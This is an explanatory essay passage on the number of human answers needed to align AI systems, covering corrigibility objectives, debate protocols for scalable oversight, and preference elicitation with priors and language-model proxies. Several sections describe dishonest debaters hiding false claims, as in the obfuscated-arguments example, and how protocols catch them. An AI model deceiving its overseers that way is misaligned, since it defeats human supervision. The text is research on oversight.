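For AI systems in general, he suggests corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides this into five objectives:

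1. Defer to people.
2. Preserve their access to the off switch.
3. Be truthful.
4. Keep side effects small.
5. Do the assigned task well.

The priorities are strictly ordered, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. He proves that an agent with these priorities is corrigible in a simplified model called the off-switch game.

For one person and one AI system, the general bound for five objectives is 133 bits at ε = 0.01, again leaving out constants, though more may be needed. With a million states and ν = 0.5, the restricted bound for the same objectives is about 10 million bits, because people and the system may have to settle what counts as a small side effect in many situations. Cutting 100 objectives to five makes both bounds 20 times smaller but leaves D unchanged.

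The case for such a list is strongest for the first four objectives, which could be much the same for everyone. The fifth has to cover whatever else a person wants from the system, and the system still has to learn what that is, even if it always lets her switch it off.

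## What can reduce the number of answers people must give?

Even an AI system with a short list of fixed values has to learn what each person wants from it. People can give fewer answers if they check only part of someone else's work, or if the questioner starts with a good guess about their preferences. Both approaches are consistent with the lower bounds because they change the problem. The communication bounds apply when each person knows only her own preferences, and the worst-case bounds apply to the hardest preferences, however rare.

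### Two helpers who disagree

In an earlier example, finding out whether any of 2^30 policies suited two people took more than a billion bits. Now suppose two AI systems have complete information about both people's opinions, but nobody trusts either system. One system claims that some policy suits both people, and the other denies it. A judge asks the first system to name the policy, which takes 30 bits, and asks each person whether she accepts it, which takes one bit per person. If both accept, the first system was right. Otherwise the judge sides with the second, which is correct as long as the first system names a suitable policy whenever there is one. The whole process takes 32 bits.

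This is a simple case of debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider two debaters who argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no problem and write a transcript of any length. The judge can read bits of the transcript or of the original data. The paper defines the problem's debate query complexity as the fewest bits the judge must read to decide every case correctly.

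Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit computes the answer in s steps, called gates, each of which combines two bits into one.

1. One debater, the writer, records the result of every gate.
2. The other debater, the critic, either accepts the calculation or names one gate whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's result and two inputs, which take three more.
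4. If the result is wrong, the critic wins. Otherwise, the writer wins, unless the critic has shown that the calculation ends in the critic's own answer.

If the final answer is false, at least one gate's result doesn't follow from its inputs, and an honest critic can point to that gate. If the writer is honest, there is no such gate to find. For s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million gates and 33 for about a billion.

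No method can do much better if the answer depends on all k bits of the data. The first bit the judge reads is always in the same place, the second is in one of two places depending on the first, and the number of possible places keeps doubling with each read. A judge who reads b bits therefore has at most 2^b − 1 possible places to look. If one of the data bits is not among them, changing it does not change the debate or which debater can win. The judge must therefore read more than log₂ k bits, which means at least 20 for a million bits of data. Even a judge who chooses bits at random and may err a third of the time must read at least log₂ k − 3 bits.

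Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads O(log k) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. A computer can solve these problems with polynomial memory and unlimited time if it also gets a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the input's length. Irving and his co-authors had already shown that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the same class without advice, by following a debate. In the new method, the writer also records every step this judge would have computed, and the critic points to one error.

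The paper's conclusion states that the judge reads about 20 bits of a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. That is close to the lower bound, but the upper bound includes a constant factor. If the judge's original calculation takes k³ gates, for example, the new judge reads up to 63 bits. That is still very few, but the theorem assumes a fixed correct answer, debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited computing power or when the judge has to consult people about their values.

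### When the disputed step is a human judgment

Suppose we want to know whether most of 1,001 people support a proposal. The writer lists everyone's opinion and keeps a running total, the critic disputes one entry, and the judge asks that person. The judge needs only one person's answer, while a pollster would need at least 501 to be certain. But this works only if the debaters already know what people think, since otherwise the critic can't tell which entry is false. Debate is therefore better suited to checking what AI systems know about people's wishes than to discovering those wishes.

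If the disputed entry is a value judgment, such as whether a side effect is acceptable, the judge may have no smaller steps to check and so have to take a person's word for it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat such judgments as defining what is correct. The paper studies a person who checks the claims of a single AI system, and its guarantees instead depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in the check.

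People's answers may also vary. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes debates in which human judgments are random and the debaters make claims about probabilities. If the debaters disagree about whether people would approve of something 50% or 60% of the time, a judge who accepts a 5% chance of error either way needs about 265 answers to decide between them.

Limited computing power causes a different difficulty, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But neither can find out which, so the critic can't point to the error.

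*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the critic express uncertainty. In the method, first published in 2025, a prover divides its claim into q subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in the next round. After d rounds, a person judges the one small claim that remains. In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't find a large error in these estimates, so it gains little from the false argument.

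Each debate uses one human judgment, and the number of debates depends on how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most ε. For example, say a drug counts as effective if most of nine studies support it. If six do, overturning the conclusion takes at least two errors among those six, so ρ is 6/2 = 3. If only five do, one error is enough, so ρ is 5.

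Suppose the argument has five levels and each claim has nine subclaims, so there are 9⁵ = 59,049 smallest claims. A critic who chooses subclaims at random may need about that many debates to find a single false one. If ρ is 3 at every level, prover–estimator debate needs about 3⁵ = 243 debates for a useful training signal, ignoring constants.

The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the original main theorem by redefining stability. Its guarantees hold on average over many questions, but not for each one. An honest prover may lose if its only argument is unstable. The proven bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For nine subclaims, that factor is about 134 million.

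*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each question. The prover says which subclaims are true, and loses if the critic finds that the argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, the critic picks one of the six supporting studies at random. If the drug isn't effective, at least two of the six claims must be false, so the critic picks a false one with probability at least 1/3. After five rounds, there is at least a 1 in 243 chance of reaching a small claim that a person will reject. With 727 debates, each needing one human judgment, the critic exposes a lie with 95% probability. An honest prover with a stable argument always wins.

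Li and colleagues also prove that if ρ is 3 at every level and the smallest claims are all separate questions, any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 219 judgments. A method that used fewer would be unlikely to check any of the claims in some set, even though the conclusion would be reversed if those claims were false.

This count includes judgments that the critic looks up before choosing what to dispute. A critic that can predict people's judgments doesn't need to look them up. Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier method, needs only one human judgment, but its running time grows in proportion to the total number of claims, which is 59,049 here.

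Judges can also make mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people overcome mistaken prior beliefs, but it didn't help weaker AI models. Developers who replace human judges with such models would save people's time but might lose the benefit of debate.

Wrong verdicts do more damage if the debaters are still learning the judge's standards. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that see only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers. If these debaters would make at most 20 mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, 100 wrong verdicts can cause on the order of 20 × 100 = 2,000 mistakes in the worst case. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, the number of mistakes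 per wrong answer it sees approaches one as wrong answers accumulate.

Competition can also slow learning. In one example, two competing debaters may give the wrong answer half the time forever, while two that cooperate make at most one mistake. The competing pair fails because a debater that can't predict which argument will convince the judge can do as well by defending a false answer as a true one.

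### Starting with a good guess

A questioner can also ask fewer questions by using what is already known about people in general. Suppose there are 1,024 types of people, and a person's type determines what she wants. If all types are equally common, finding her type takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 yes-or-no questions.

Suppose that 90% of people belong to one type, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the remaining 1,023 types. The questioner first asks whether the person is the common type. Nine people in ten say yes and are finished. The rest answer up to ten more questions, so the average is about 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 questions.

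Entropy limits these savings. It is the sum of p · log₂(1/p) over all types, where p is the share of people with each type. Here it is 0.14 for the common type plus 1.33 for all the others, or about 1.47 bits. No method can average fewer questions than the entropy (*Twenty (simple) questions*, 2016), and the best method averages at most one more (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, *The entropy of lies*, 2018). If all types are equally common, the entropy is log₂ K, so the prior (the questioner's initial beliefs) saves nothing. Even when the prior lowers the average, some people may have to answer more questions. In this example, an unusual person may have to answer 11 instead of ten.

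The best questions can be complicated, such as "Is your type one of these 400?" Dagan and colleagues show that questions of the form "Is your type's number at most 300?" are nearly as good. They also consider people who sometimes answer falsely. With 1,024 equally common types, each false answer the questioner must allow for adds about log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 questions.

In practice, the prior can come from data about other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that learns which preferences tend to occur together. For example, people who dislike a conversational tone often want formal definitions. When a new user says she dislikes this tone, CAPE raises its estimate of how likely she is to want formal definitions and asks about them next.

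The test of CAPE used simulated users, each of whom had preferences about two to four things, such as tone or level of detail. After up to five questions, a language model wrote an answer for the user. The answer scored 0% if it was no better than one written without knowing the user's preferences, and 100% if it was as good as one written with full knowledge of them.

| Method | Questions | Average score |
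|---|---|---|
| Assume everyone has average preferences | 0 | 75.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5% |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8% |

Reinforcement learning needed 2.5 to more than 15 times as many questions as CAPE to reach the same score. But a method that asked nothing and assumed average preferences already reached 75.5%, so CAPE's five questions added only about five percentage points. Choosing informative questions instead of random ones saved about one question. Most of the benefit came from data other people had already supplied.

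For new settings without such data, *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) uses a language model to simulate many people. The questioner starts with a probability for each simulated person and updates it as the real user answers.

### Language models that answer for people

A language model can also act as a person's proxy, answering detailed questions for them. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) adds such proxies to the auction described earlier, in which the auctioneer keeps a provisional model of each bidder. The proxy asks its bidder one open question, such as what she plans to use the items for, then estimates her value for every bundle.

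In simulated auctions of six items, these proxies reached 75% of the best total value after two interactions with each bidder. Proxies that skipped the open question needed four, and the classical method needed ten. The classical method can learn which bundles a bidder values only from her answers, while a language model can guess that someone who wants a tablet may also want a stylus. Six items make only 64 possible bundles, so the experiment doesn't show whether proxies would save as many interactions in large auctions.

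*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested proxies that answer questions for students choosing courses. Each simulated student filled in a form, making realistic mistakes, and wrote one description of her preferences. A proxy then answered about 300 comparisons between course schedules for her. Compared with using the form alone, this raised the value of her final schedule by 19.3%, while having students answer 20 comparisons themselves raised it by 14.2%.

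The 300 answers contain no information about the student beyond what is in her form and description. The proxy only combines what she wrote with general knowledge about students and puts it in a format the allocation method can use. At roughly one bit per letter, a common estimate for English, her 150-word description contains several hundred bits, compared with 20 bits for 20 comparisons. Counting questions therefore exaggerates the saving, although people may still find it easier to write a paragraph than to make the comparisons.

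The proxies answered 72–75% of comparisons correctly. To see how much accuracy matters, the researchers also simulated proxies that made independent random mistakes:

| Proxy's accuracy | Change in the schedule's value |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

In theory, the student's true preferences fit the proxy's answers best as long as the proxy is right more than 50% of the time. With a limited number of answers, however, a 55% accurate proxy left students worse off than the form alone. The real proxies also helped less than the simulated one with 70% accuracy, though the difference is close to the margin of error. Their mistakes may have followed a pattern, so that more answers didn't cancel them out.

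Language models have improved since these experiments, which mostly used small models from 2024. In a pilot test by Soumalias and colleagues, a stronger model was right more than 80% of the time. But both experiments also used language models to write the simulated people's descriptions, and real people may forget to mention what matters most to them.

### How many dimensions do values have?

People would need to answer fewer questions if human values varied along only a few dimensions. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that they do, because evolution could shape motivation only through a few simple channels in the brain. It applies Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's formula for learning from demonstrations of a person's behaviour. If decisions have consequences about 100 steps ahead and the learner is allowed to lose 10%, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations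 for ten dimensions and 21 billion for 1,000.

Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations and doesn't show that fewer would fail, so the essay is wrong to treat the larger number as a requirement when it says that learning such complex values would be hopeless. The lower bound derived earlier for noisy comparisons, with a permitted error of 0.1, is only about 2,900 comparisons for ten dimensions and 290,000 for 1,000 dimensions. Having fewer dimensions helps, but needing 1,000 would not by itself make learning impossible.

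As evidence, the essay cites research on the internal workings of language models, including a study in which four components that accounted for about 15% of the variation reproduced nearly all the effect of training on human preferences. A commenter objects that a model may have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien with one number. The number is useful only to a listener who already has the concept. Similarly, ten answers might locate someone on ten known dimensions, but they can't teach a learner what the dimensions mean.

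Another commenter points out that a model with eight billion parameters can store a decent approximation of goodness in at most eight gigabytes. That is up to 64 billion bits, far more than anyone could supply by answering questions. The model learned the approximation from text people had already written, so its users don't have to supply that information again.

The essay also proposes a way to test whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of people's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and then level off. That pattern would be useful evidence, but only about the kinds of choices tested. If the comparisons were all about writing style, ten dimensions might predict people's choices well and still omit what they care about in an emergency.

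### When the guess is wrong

A questioner with a wrong prior can still make correct decisions. Suppose she believes that 90% of people belong to the common type when only 50% do. If she still asks each person whether they belong to it, and keeps asking until she knows their type, she needs about 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 questions per person on average instead of the two she expected, but she gets everyone right. If she is so confident that she asks nothing, she is wrong about half the people and has no answers that could reveal the mistake.

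Noisy answers make it harder for unusual people to correct the questioner. Say she believes that only 1% of people want formal answers, and each reply is accurate 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one reply in favour of formality raises the probability that this person wants it to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%.

After two replies that point to unusual tastes, the questioner is 45% sure that the person has them, after three 88%, and after four 98.5%. The questioner is 99% sure of a typical person's tastes before she answers anything, but needs four replies to be 95% sure of someone with unusual tastes. If the prior had given those tastes zero probability, no number of replies would be enough. Restricting valuations to a simple class, as many auction results do, rules out all other preferences in the same way.

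Bose and colleagues warn that priors learned from a population can reproduce its biases. They recommend telling users when a system relies on inferred preferences and letting them correct it. Huang and colleagues offer a more automatic safeguard, a hybrid proxy that starts with a language model's guesses, then switches to classical queries and gives the remaining guesses 5% less weight at each step. In their simulations, the proxy learned bidders' exact valuations but took about ten more steps than the classical method because some of the language model's early questions were inefficient.
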